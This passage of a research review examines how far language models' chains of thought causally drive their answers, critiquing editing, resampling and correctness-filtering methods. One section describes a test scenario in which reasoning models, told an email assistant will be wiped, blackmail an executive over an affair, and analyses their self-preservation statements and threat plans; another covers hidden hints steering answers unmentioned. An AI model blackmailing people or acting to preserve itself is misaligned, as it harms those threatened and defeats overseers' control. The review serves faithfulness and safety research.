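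They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule, but that for code the tool had blocked an active bypass. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the tool does the calculation and also leaves the model only text to copy, with no chance to choose a different answer. The size of the improvement is uncertain too, since the starting gaps quoted for AVeriTeC (up to 63 points for Qwen3-8B) don't match the main results (41 points for the same model).

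The tool also lowered average accuracy, from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. The answers now depended fully on what the models had written, including their mistakes.

Stronger instructions had mixed effects. One version of the prompt warned that someone might have altered the text and instructed the model to prefer the text in a conflict. A stronger version called the text the ultimate truth. On AVeriTeC, the stronger version raised the share that fit both times from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1-70B, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen3-8B. The two larger models could evidently follow many edits that they had rejected under the ordinary prompt. Rejecting them was reasonable, since that prompt gave no instruction to let a checklist override the evidence next to it. On code traces, the instructions made no difference to Qwen3-235B,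 which stayed at about 0.15.

Finally, they used DPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer answers that follow an edited text over answers that stick to the original. The share of answers that fit both before and after the edit rose most for Qwen3-8B on RiceChem, from 0.52 to 0.73. But most of that gain seems to come from better counting, because the share that fit before any edit rose from 0.63 to 0.86, while the share of those that also fit afterwards rose only from about 83% to 85%. On AVeriTeC, the same model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the share that fit both times fell from 0.31 to 0.29. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 3 points or less on three of the tasks, and its 12-point gain on code varied widely between training runs.

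### Planted arguments in reasoning models

Reasoning models write free-form text, so there is usually no rule for working out what an edit implies. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) instead planted a whole argument for a particular wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote these arguments for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including math, code and law. The researchers put each argument at the start of a model's thinking text and let the model continue. They used only cases where the argument conflicted with the model's original reasoning.

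A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- Its original output holds the same position from reasoning to answer, or explains any change.
- The new output does the same, with the planted argument as its beginning.
- The position of the reasoning or the answer differs from the original.

Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs failed. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. It was lowest on code (24%) and math (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%).

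The third condition makes these figures hard to interpret. Suppose a model originally argued for A, and the planted argument favors B. The model explains the mistake in the planted argument and answers A. Its reasoning is consistent and easy to follow, but the formula counts it as unfaithful because its position hasn't changed. Han, Lee and Do elsewhere present self-correction as faithful. They attribute 54% of the failures on math and 51% of those on code to a lack of change, and a capable model should often notice a planted error in these areas. Some unknown part of the 49.7% is therefore good behavior.

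The code and math problems were also the least reliable. Human reviewers accepted 13 of 20 sampled code problems and 15 of 20 math problems as properly constructed, compared with 98 of 100 in the other areas.

Inconsistencies are stronger evidence of a problem. For a version of Qwen-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 69% of failures were inconsistencies after the planted argument. Most often, the model switched positions between its continued reasoning and its explanation without giving a reason, so a reader can't tell from the reasoning why it answered as it did. The judge model that identified these positions agreed with human annotators about 95% of the time.

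A small additional test shows that results can depend heavily on whether the model treats the planted text as its own. Han, Lee and Do couldn't insert text into the thinking of commercial models, so they put it in an earlier turn of the conversation and asked the model to continue. On math, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-5.1 scored 13%. GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticized it. That response is sensible, but the test was not designed to measure it, so they left both models out of the main comparison.

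### An audit of an agent

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applied a similar method to a GPT-4o agent. It reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step, let the agent continue, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how similar the new answer was to the old one. A very similar answer counted as a violation. The violation rate was 77% overall, 96% on science, 92% on general knowledge and 20% on math.

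These numbers deserve little weight. The paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but reports results for only 30 reasoning traces, too few to produce the rates for the three categories. A rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces, 92% at least 12, and 20% at least 5, or 40 in total.

Like the third condition in RFEval, the test also penalizes the model for corrections it states openly. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in its next steps and returned to its original view. In the paper's main example, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave nearly the same answer as before. The lower rate on math fits other evidence that models depend more on their written steps when they have to calculate, but this experiment adds little to that evidence.

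## Causal dependence between individual reasoning steps

Corrupting or replacing a whole chain of thought can show that the answer depends on it, but not on which parts. A reasoning model often writes more than a hundred sentences before it answers. Some set the direction of the solution, while others repeat or check what the model has already written. To tell them apart, researchers split the text into sentences and treat each one as a variable. They draw an arrow from one sentence to a later one if changing the first changes what the model writes in place of the second.

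The arrow represents a direct effect if the researchers hold the sentences in between fixed, and the total effect if they let the model rewrite everything after the change.

### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured total effects in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. These 20 texts averaged 144 sentences. To measure how much a sentence S matters, they did the following:

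1. They cut the text just before S and let the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each time, it wrote some new sentence T in place of S and then new reasoning.
2. They did the same from just after S, so that S stayed in the text.
3. From the runs without S, they kept only those in which T differed in meaning from S. They judged this with an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, and counted a similarity below 0.8 as different.
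4. They compared the answers in the two sets of runs.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(Y \mid T \not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(Y \mid S)\,\big]$$

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is never negative, so a high value can mean that the sentence helped or did harm.

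A made-up example shows why the third step matters. Suppose the model is right in 80% of the runs that keep S. Of the 100 runs without S, 70 restate its idea and are also right 80% of the time, while the other 30 are right 40% of the time. Comparing only those 30 with the runs that keep S gives an importance of 0.38 (using natural logarithms and counting answers only as right or wrong). Using all 100 gives 0.04, because most of them restate the idea.

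All the runs share the same text up to the cut, so the comparison is causal without a hand-written replacement sentence. But the filter is rough. Its cutoff of 0.8 is the median similarity across all replacements, so half of them count as different by construction. Two sentences that differ only in a number would probably count as the same, which could hide the effect of an arithmetic error. The estimate also becomes noisy when fewer than about ten runs pass the filter.

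### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. Plans and expressions of doubt (including backtracking) had higher counterfactual importance on average than recalled facts and calculations. The same was true of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. In the 14-billion model, plans and doubts made up about 30% of all sentences, and facts and calculations about 53%.

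Forcing the model to answer right after each sentence, much as the truncation tests do, changed the ranking. Calculations then seemed to matter most. This method assigns importance to the sentence where the result becomes available, even if an earlier sentence had already made that calculation almost certain.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13 the model suggested converting the number to decimal, which led it to the right answer. This sentence contains no calculation, but it had the highest counterfactual importance in the text. Of five alternatives the model wrote in its place, three led to a wrong answer. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's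 role, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

Calculations may be necessary even if resampling gives them low importance. The model presumably writes a line such as 6 × 65536 = 393216 in nearly every run, which leaves few runs without it to compare. Resampling measures how the outcome changes when the model writes a different step, so it can't measure the importance of a step that the model always writes the same way. A wrong number in that line could still make the answer wrong, and a corruption test would detect this. The selection of problems also matters, because when a model nearly always succeeds, there are few sentences that could affect whether it does.

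To find arrows between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues measured how much keeping S changes the probability that a later sentence F, or something close to it, appears:

$$\text{importance}(S \to F) = P(F \text{ appears} \mid S) - P(F \text{ appears} \mid T \not\approx S)$$

The table gives some values for the problem of finding how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book.

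| Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to count the 4s in the units place | Starts with the 4s | +0.39 |
| Calculates a difference of 89 | Remarks that this seems large | +0.24 |
| Remarks that this seems large | Decides to go through the steps again | +0.32 |
| Adds up the 4s to get 187 | Rechecks the 4s in the hundreds place | −0.22 |
| Rechecks the 4s in the hundreds place | States the final answer | +0.41 |

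The pattern is easy to follow, as a surprising result leads to doubt and doubt leads to checks. But the final answer was still wrong, because the model counted 48 4s in the units place when there are 49. The difference should have been 90. A strong arrow from a doubt to a check shows that the doubt caused the check, but the check can still miss the error.

As a comparison, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. This is closer to a direct effect than a total one. The two methods agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement between direct and total effects is expected, but blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

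### Ideas that come back

The filter checks only the sentence that replaces S. The model might write something different there and return to the original idea two sentences later. That run would count as one without the idea, even though its answer may depend on it. *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by the same group, therefore measures how persistent an idea is. The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers resample from the position of S and look for the sentence in the new text that is most similar to it.
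2. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has survived. They add 1 to the count and resample again from the place where it reappeared.
3. They stop when no similar sentence appears, or after a set number of rounds.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. The researchers then recompute importance using only runs in which the idea never reappears. If T_j is the sentence at position j in the new text, and S was at position i, the corrected measure is

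$$\text{importance}^{++}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(Y \mid T_j \not\approx S \text{ for all } j \geq i)\,\big\|\,p(Y \mid S)\,\big]$$

They applied this to a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, sometimes responded with blackmail. For each model, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

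Under the original measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. Under the corrected measure, plans, such as a decision to threaten the executive with exposure, had a clearly larger effect. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that divergence would be a change of two to four percentage points. These statements were also the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

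The method itself partly produces the result for plans. A run that never mentions threatening the executive is very unlikely to end in a threat, so choosing runs without the plan comes close to choosing runs without blackmail. Selecting runs by what the model wrote after the change loses the main advantage of resampling, which is that the two sets differ only by chance.

The near-zero result for self-preservation is harder to explain away like this, but it doesn't show that the models had no such motive. The prompt tells the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and that instruction remains when a sentence about survival is removed from the reasoning. *Thought Branches* presents the result as a null finding and notes that a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes.

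Another experiment in the paper shows that looking only at which sentences accompany which answers can be misleading. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule causal effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the résumé.

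### What readers expect

If a chain of thought is to work as an explanation, a reader should have some idea of which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this using direct effects. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. With M for the model's next sentence, q for the question and s_c for the deleted sentence, there is an arrow to the target s_t if

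$$M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

They ran the models at temperature zero, so only the deletion could change the output. A language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. They counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out everything in between.

They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree. The questions used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving 15 grade-school math problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the changed target sentence.

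Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed on an answer, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for R1's reasoning but 21% for Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

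Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg conclude that people understand these texts differently from how models use them. The examples suggest a narrower conclusion. In one, the target sentence says that each sprint is 60 meters, and the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that line, the model instead starts to say what it should find first. Both continuations are sensible, and a small change could easily switch the model from one to the other. In another example, the correct choice is "Okay, let's see," which no reader could work out from the content.

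The study shows that people are bad at predicting how a deletion will affect the next sentence. It doesn't show that they misunderstand how the solution works, or that the deleted filler affected the final answer. Asking people which deletions would change the answer to a hard problem would be a better test of whether they can use these texts to check a model.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A step can matter because the answer would fail without it, or because adding it would rescue an answer that would otherwise fail. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt Judea Pearl's definitions of necessary and sufficient causes to reasoning steps. Let S now be a whole chain, and let S′ be the same chain with one step replaced by a wrong one and the later steps regenerated. Let Y_S and Y_S′ be the answers that follow from each,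 and y the correct answer. Then

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{S'} \neq y \mid Y_S = y), \qquad \text{PS} = P(Y_S = y \mid Y_{S'} \neq y)$$

$$\text{PNS} = P(Y_S = y \text{ and } Y_{S'} \neq y)$$

PN is the probability of necessity, PS is the probability of sufficiency, and PNS is the probability that the step is both necessary and sufficient. Yu, Wang and colleagues define sufficiency for a whole chain, relative to a chain that failed. Here the failed chain is the one with the altered step.

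No single run produces both Y_S and Y_S′, so an experimenter has to estimate PNS from separate runs. This is possible under an assumption called monotonicity, which says that a wrong step never turns a wrong answer into a right one. PNS is then the difference in accuracy, which is the average treatment effect of the step:

$$\text{PNS} = P(Y_S = y) - P(Y_{S'} = y)$$

Suppose a solution to 99² + 99 + 1 restates the problem, computes 99² = 9,801, adds 99 and then adds 1 to get 9,901. In this hypothetical example, a model given the chain answers correctly 90% of the time. If the value for 99² is wrong, the model notices the mistake and answers correctly only 30% of the time. For this step, PNS is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. PN is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, so about two thirds of the correct answers depended on the step. PS is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, so restoring the correct value would fix most of the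 wrong answers that the model gives without it. If replacing the restatement leaves accuracy at 90%, all three values for that step are zero.

Monotonicity can fail, as it did when random digits improved GPT-3.5's additions in one of Bao and colleagues' runs. Without the assumption, the accuracies in the example only place PNS between 0.6 and 0.7. If the original chain always gives the right answer, PNS is exactly 1 − P(Y_S′ = y), even without the assumption.

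Yu, Wang and colleagues rely on this case. They start from chains that reach the right answer, replace each step in turn, regenerate the rest several times, and delete steps whose PNS falls below a threshold. A second model judges whether each regenerated solution is coherent as well as correct, so their scores are not pure probabilities of a right answer. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-72B:

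| Problems | Average number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| AIME (advanced competition) | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

Three quarters of the steps on the easy problems were unnecessary, but almost none were on the hardest ones. The procedure uses the correct answer to decide which steps to keep, so the gains in accuracy don't show that the model would do better if it wrote less.

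### Scores from ratings and from unlearning

Rerunning a model many times for every sentence takes a lot of compute, and some researchers have looked for other ways to score steps. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's "CoT average causal effect" as a weighted sum of its effect on the answer and its effect on the next step. A separate score covers the first step's effect on answering the question. The definitions use Pearl's do-notation, but the researchers get the numbers by asking a language model to rate each effect out of 100, not by intervening on the steps.

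Such ratings can still help find bad steps. When Fu, Ding and colleagues had models rewrite low-scoring steps, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on competition math was 88.2%, compared with 82.0% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. But a rating only measures whether a step looks like a good reason for what follows. A step could get the highest rating even if nothing the model wrote afterward depended on it.

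In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervene on the model rather than the text, because a model can repair edited text and later steps left in place may still contain the deleted information.

For each step, they take the text before it, h, and have the model answer immediately, which gives an answer a. They then train a copy of the model to be less likely to write that step after h, while a penalty keeps its other predictions close to the original. The step's credit is the change in the model's confidence in a:

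$$c = \big|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a \mid h) - \ell_{\text{unlearned}}(a \mid h)\,\big|$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If it falls from −0.2 to −1.5, the credit is 1.3.

Unlearning a high-credit step changed the model's later answers much more often than unlearning a low-credit one. Accuracy on unrelated problems was similar after both kinds of unlearning, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the difference. Deleting low-credit steps from finished texts also preserved accuracy better than deleting steps chosen by how much attention they received.

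This credit measures a different kind of dependence from the other measures. Li, Bai and colleagues never include the step in the prompt when they measure confidence. They assume that the model has formed an idea of the step before writing it, and they test whether its answer depends on that idea. In a long multiplication, the model may be unable to anticipate a partial product until it has written out the earlier digits. Such a step could get little credit even if the final answer depends entirely on the written number.

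### Text the model would not write

Many of the edits described so far insert text that the model would be unlikely to write itself. *Thought Branches* compares such edits with resampled ones. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from other texts. For the resampled version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and picked those with the intended meaning.

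Sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Resampled ones had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated it. The researchers also checked whether the model reacted to the inserted sentence in the text right after it:

| Task | Model ignored handwritten sentence | Model ignored resampled sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% |
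| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| Competition math | 9.2% | 32.3% |

On math, the models ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones. The researchers suggest that corrections in math depend less on context. Their criticism of handwritten edits therefore may not apply to arithmetic, where most of the corruption tests took place.

Since a language model sees only the text, the resampled sentences must work better than the handwritten ones because their content is different. A handwritten sentence might be a question about whether the approach is right, while the model's own version is an objection that the idea just written is speculative, which is harder to ignore.

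Resampling can only test alternatives that the model sometimes writes. If the model never makes a mistake in a simple sum, resampling can't show what effect a mistake there would have. Resampling is the better way to study how a model normally reaches its answers, but researchers have to insert errors themselves to test whether the model would notice them.

### Redundant steps

Removing one step at a time also gives misleading results when two steps are redundant. Suppose two sentences state the same fact and the model needs at least one of them to reach its answer. Deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so each gets an importance of zero, even though deleting both would change the answer.

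One question in the human study may be an example. Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the early sentence that says Charleston has four times as many. Deleting that sentence had no effect, probably because the sentence just before the target repeats the information. The participants had found a real logical dependency, but the test counted their answer as wrong.

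The corrected measure in *Thought Branches* accounts for repetitions of one idea, but not for different ideas that support the same answer. In the base-16 problem, a model can reach 19 bits by converting to decimal or by dropping the leading zero. If the model would use either route when it missed the other, neither would look important. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully address such cases.

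One remedy is to remove steps in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. A text of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and 100 runs for each would take more than a million runs. Yu, Wang and colleagues prune steps repeatedly. This should keep the last copy of a necessary fact, because that copy becomes necessary once the others are gone. The order of removal determines which copy is left, so the final list of necessary steps is one of several possible lists.

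Another option is to add steps cumulatively. In *Thought Branches*, the researchers took 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint had led a model to a wrong answer but its reasoning never mentioned the hint. They pasted the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually rather than jumping at any one sentence. The hint had also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so part of its influence lay in doubts that the model never raised, which no test that deletes sentences from the finished text could find.

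## Task difficulty and the choice of which answers to count

The result of a causal structure test can change with the model or the set of problems. GPT-4's answers depended on its written steps when it multiplied but not when it added. The result also depends on which answers researchers count. If they drop every problem the model got wrong, they learn nothing about how it uses its reasoning on those problems.

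### Editing one step on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how the effect of an edit varies with difficulty. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. They used the GSM8K word problems, exam questions from MMLU (multiple choice, in subjects from psychology to abstract algebra) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The procedure had three steps:

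1. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly in three or more steps.
2. They changed one step, located a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
3. They deleted everything after that step and had the model continue to a new answer.

On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an operator. For example, a step that added 3 apples to 5 might instead add 7 and get 12. On MMLU and BBH, they changed the text, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one. This gave 21,238 continuations for Gemma. They repeated the experiment on two other models. The table shows the share of edits that led to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in parentheses.

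| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| Qwen-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through more often on tasks where the model was less accurate. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends on its reasoning on hard tasks but not on easy ones.

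"Decorative" is too strong a word, because the model kept writing after the edit and could redo the calculation in the text and take its answer from there. Bao and colleagues found that putting random digits throughout the reasoning ruined nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers on GSM8K. That was a different model, but a single step can be replaceable even when the reasoning as a whole is essential. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found an extreme case in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* by deleting one sentence at a time. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model, from 2% to 96% on GSM8K, yet only about 1% of the individual reasoning steps were necessary.

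The difference between MMLU and BBH may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found a wrong answer in 6 of 25 on BBH, 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K. The automatic labels had counted 11 wrong answers among the same 25 BBH continuations. The software that extracted the answers had often mistaken a stray "A" for the model's choice.

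### Separating difficulty from the type of edit

GSM8K was the easiest task and also the only one with numerical edits, so either could explain the low rate there. Jia and Mu therefore tried text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks.

| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Comparing text edits on GSM8K (6.5%) with numerical edits on hard arithmetic (64.5%) would change both the task difficulty and the type of edit. With numerical edits, the rate is 60.6 points higher on hard arithmetic than on GSM8K, and with text edits it is 12.1 points higher. On hard arithmetic, the rate is 45.9 points higher with numerical edits than with text edits.

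The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number in the multistep arithmetic led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, and more than doubling the number led to one 64.5% of the time. If Gemma recovered mainly by noticing implausible numbers, the small errors should have caused many more wrong answers than the large ones.

Jia and Mu also fitted a logistic regression to 28,584 continuations, including those from the extra experiments. The regression used the type of edit, the difficulty of the task and their interaction to predict whether an edit would lead to a wrong answer. They judged each factor's contribution by how much it lowered the deviance, which measures how badly the regression fits the data.

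| Factor, in order of entry | Reduction in deviance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of edit | 29.4 | 0.8% |
| Difficulty | 3,567.0 | 98.8% |
| Interaction | 13.8 | 0.4% |

When they entered difficulty first, its share was still 96.7%. These are shares of the explained deviance, and the published rates imply that all three factors together explain only about 11% of the total deviance. The regression therefore omits most of what determines whether an error carries through.

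The regression's figure of 0.8% also understates how much the type of edit matters. The regression measures difficulty by ranking four groups of tasks, and the top group, multistep arithmetic, contains only numerical edits. It therefore can't separate the effect of hard arithmetic from the effect of editing its numbers. The type of edit has the opposite effect on other tasks. Text edits led to wrong answers in 41% to 52% of cases on abstract algebra, college mathematics and formal logic, while numerical edits did so in only 7% to 19% of cases on these subjects and high-school mathematics. These opposite effects partly cancel because the regression has a single term for the type of edit.

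### What accuracy says about difficulty

Jia and Mu define difficulty by how often the model itself gets a task right, which combines the difficulty of the task with the ability of the model. They acknowledge this and describe their result as a pattern in difficulty relative to the model. Accuracy does not determine how often edits lead to wrong answers. Llama on GSM8K, Gemma on BBH and the distilled Qwen model on MMLU all have accuracies between 52% and 58%, but edits led to wrong answers in 12.4%, 40.9% and 2.7% of cases, respectively.

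They regard the comparison between MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence, because all the questions have four options and received the same kinds of edit. Text edits led to a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

Lucky guesses could produce much of this difference. Suppose a model knows some of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. At 93% accuracy, fewer than 3% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, compared with about 59% at 36% accuracy. A lucky guess is likely to change when almost anything in the text changes, whether or not the model was relying on the edited step. Making a harmless change to the same step would show how often this happens. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in multistep arithmetic, because it's hard to guess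 the right integer.

Other evidence for an effect of difficulty does not depend on keeping only correct answers. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly a probe and a second model reading the text improved at predicting the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, with an average difference in slope of 0.012. On MMLU the difference was 0.417, because the probe could predict the answer from the start. The same MMLU questions seem to have been harder for smaller models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning.

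Low accuracy can also go with *less* reliance on the text. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 open models problems in which four letters start in four boxes and trade places between 2 and 24 times. The model writes down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a different valid one and checked whether everything the model wrote afterward followed from it. Only one continuation is correct after each edit, so a model can't get credit for an arbitrary wrong answer.

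| Model | Correct steps before the edit | Followed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The correlation between the two columns was 0.99 across all 25 models. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* found that more accurate models seemed to rely on their reasoning less. After correcting for the models' tendency to pick certain options, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

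The two results are compatible because accuracy reflects both how much a model needs the steps and how well it can carry them out. In the box problems, every model needed the steps, since none could manage four or more swaps without writing them down. The weaker models often failed to follow an edit because they couldn't track the boxes. By contrast, a stronger model can answer many multiple-choice questions without any steps. Reporting accuracy with and without reasoning separately would measure difficulty better. That comparison matched where Bao and colleagues found an effect of GPT-4's reasoning.

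### Why scoring only correct answers changes the result

Jia and Mu started with 11,390 questions and kept 7,691, because they counted an error as carried through when a right answer became wrong. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, analyzed what this kind of filter does to a score. Their causal model has seven variables:

| Variable | Direct causes |
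|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task (D) | None |
| Whether the model has a shortcut to the answer (S) | D |
| Whether the model relies on its written reasoning (R) | D |
| Whether that reasoning is correct | D, R |
| Whether the original answer is correct (C) | D, R, S, correctness of the reasoning |
| Whether the experimenter makes an edit | None (random) |
| Whether the answer responds properly to the edit (A) | D, R, S, correctness of the reasoning, the edit |

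There is no arrow between C and A, but they share several causes, so one would expect them to be correlated. Let both be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score over all answers is E[A]. The score over correct answers is the share of answers that are correct and also respond properly, E[AC], divided by the share that are correct, P(C = 1). The gap between the two scores is

$$\Delta = \frac{E[AC]}{P(C=1)} - E[A]$$

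With both terms over the denominator P(C = 1), the numerator becomes E[AC] − E[A] × P(C = 1). Since P(C = 1) is also the mean of C, this numerator is the covariance of A and C, so

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

This formula is an identity, so it holds whether or not the causal model is right. Suppose a language model answers 700 of 1,000 problems correctly. It responds properly to an edit on 80% of those (560) and on 50% of the other 300 (150). The score is 80% among correct answers but 71% overall, a gap of 9 points. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.56 − 0.71 × 0.7 = 0.063, and 0.063 / 0.7 = 0.09.

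Equivalently, the gap equals the share of wrong answers times the difference between the two rates, here 0.3 × 30 = 9 points. A second model with the same two rates that got only 400 problems right would also score 80% among correct answers, but 62% overall, so the filter would hide a real difference between the models.

### Difficulty, reliance and shortcuts

Difficulty can produce a gap by acting as a confounder:

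$$C \leftarrow D \rightarrow A$$

Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer and a 90% chance of a proper response to an edit. For the hard half, both chances are 50%. Within each half the two outcomes are independent, so counting only correct answers doesn't change the rate of proper responses there. But easy problems make up a larger share of the correct answers than of the whole set, so the overall rate rises from 70% to about 76%.

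Fixing the difficulty does not remove every gap, because reliance and shortcuts both affect correctness:

$$R \rightarrow C \leftarrow S$$

Suppose the model relies on its reasoning half of the time and, independently, has a shortcut half of the time. It answers correctly in either case, but its answer responds properly to an edit only when it relies on its reasoning. Then 75% of answers are correct, and the score is 67% among those but 50% overall. Correctness is a collider, so anyone who looked only at correct answers would wrongly conclude that having a shortcut makes the model rely less on its reasoning.

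The gap in the average score along this path arises because reliance makes a correct answer more likely. Pan and Pan write that the gap requires shortcuts, but their formula for this case gives the largest gap without them. If the model never had a shortcut, it would be correct only when it relied on its reasoning, so the score would be 100% among correct answers and 50% overall. The gap would vanish if the model always had a shortcut, because every answer would then be correct. The collider instead creates the false relation between reliance and shortcuts.

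Counting only correct answers can, in principle, reverse the ranking of two models by how often they rely on their reasoning. In one of Pan and Pan's calculations, a model that relies on its reasoning 45% of the time scores 50% among correct answers, while one that does so 70% of the time scores 31%. This calculation assumes that relying on the reasoning without a shortcut leads to a right answer only one time in 1,000. When they raised that rate to one in ten, almost all the reversals disappeared.

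### How large the gap is

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. For GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the counts were:

| Original answer | Proper response to the edit | No proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 299 | 216 |
| Wrong | 208 | 277 |

The score is 58.1% (299/515) among correct answers and 50.7% (507/1,000) overall, a gap of 7.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and of these, only the 6.0-point gap was significant.

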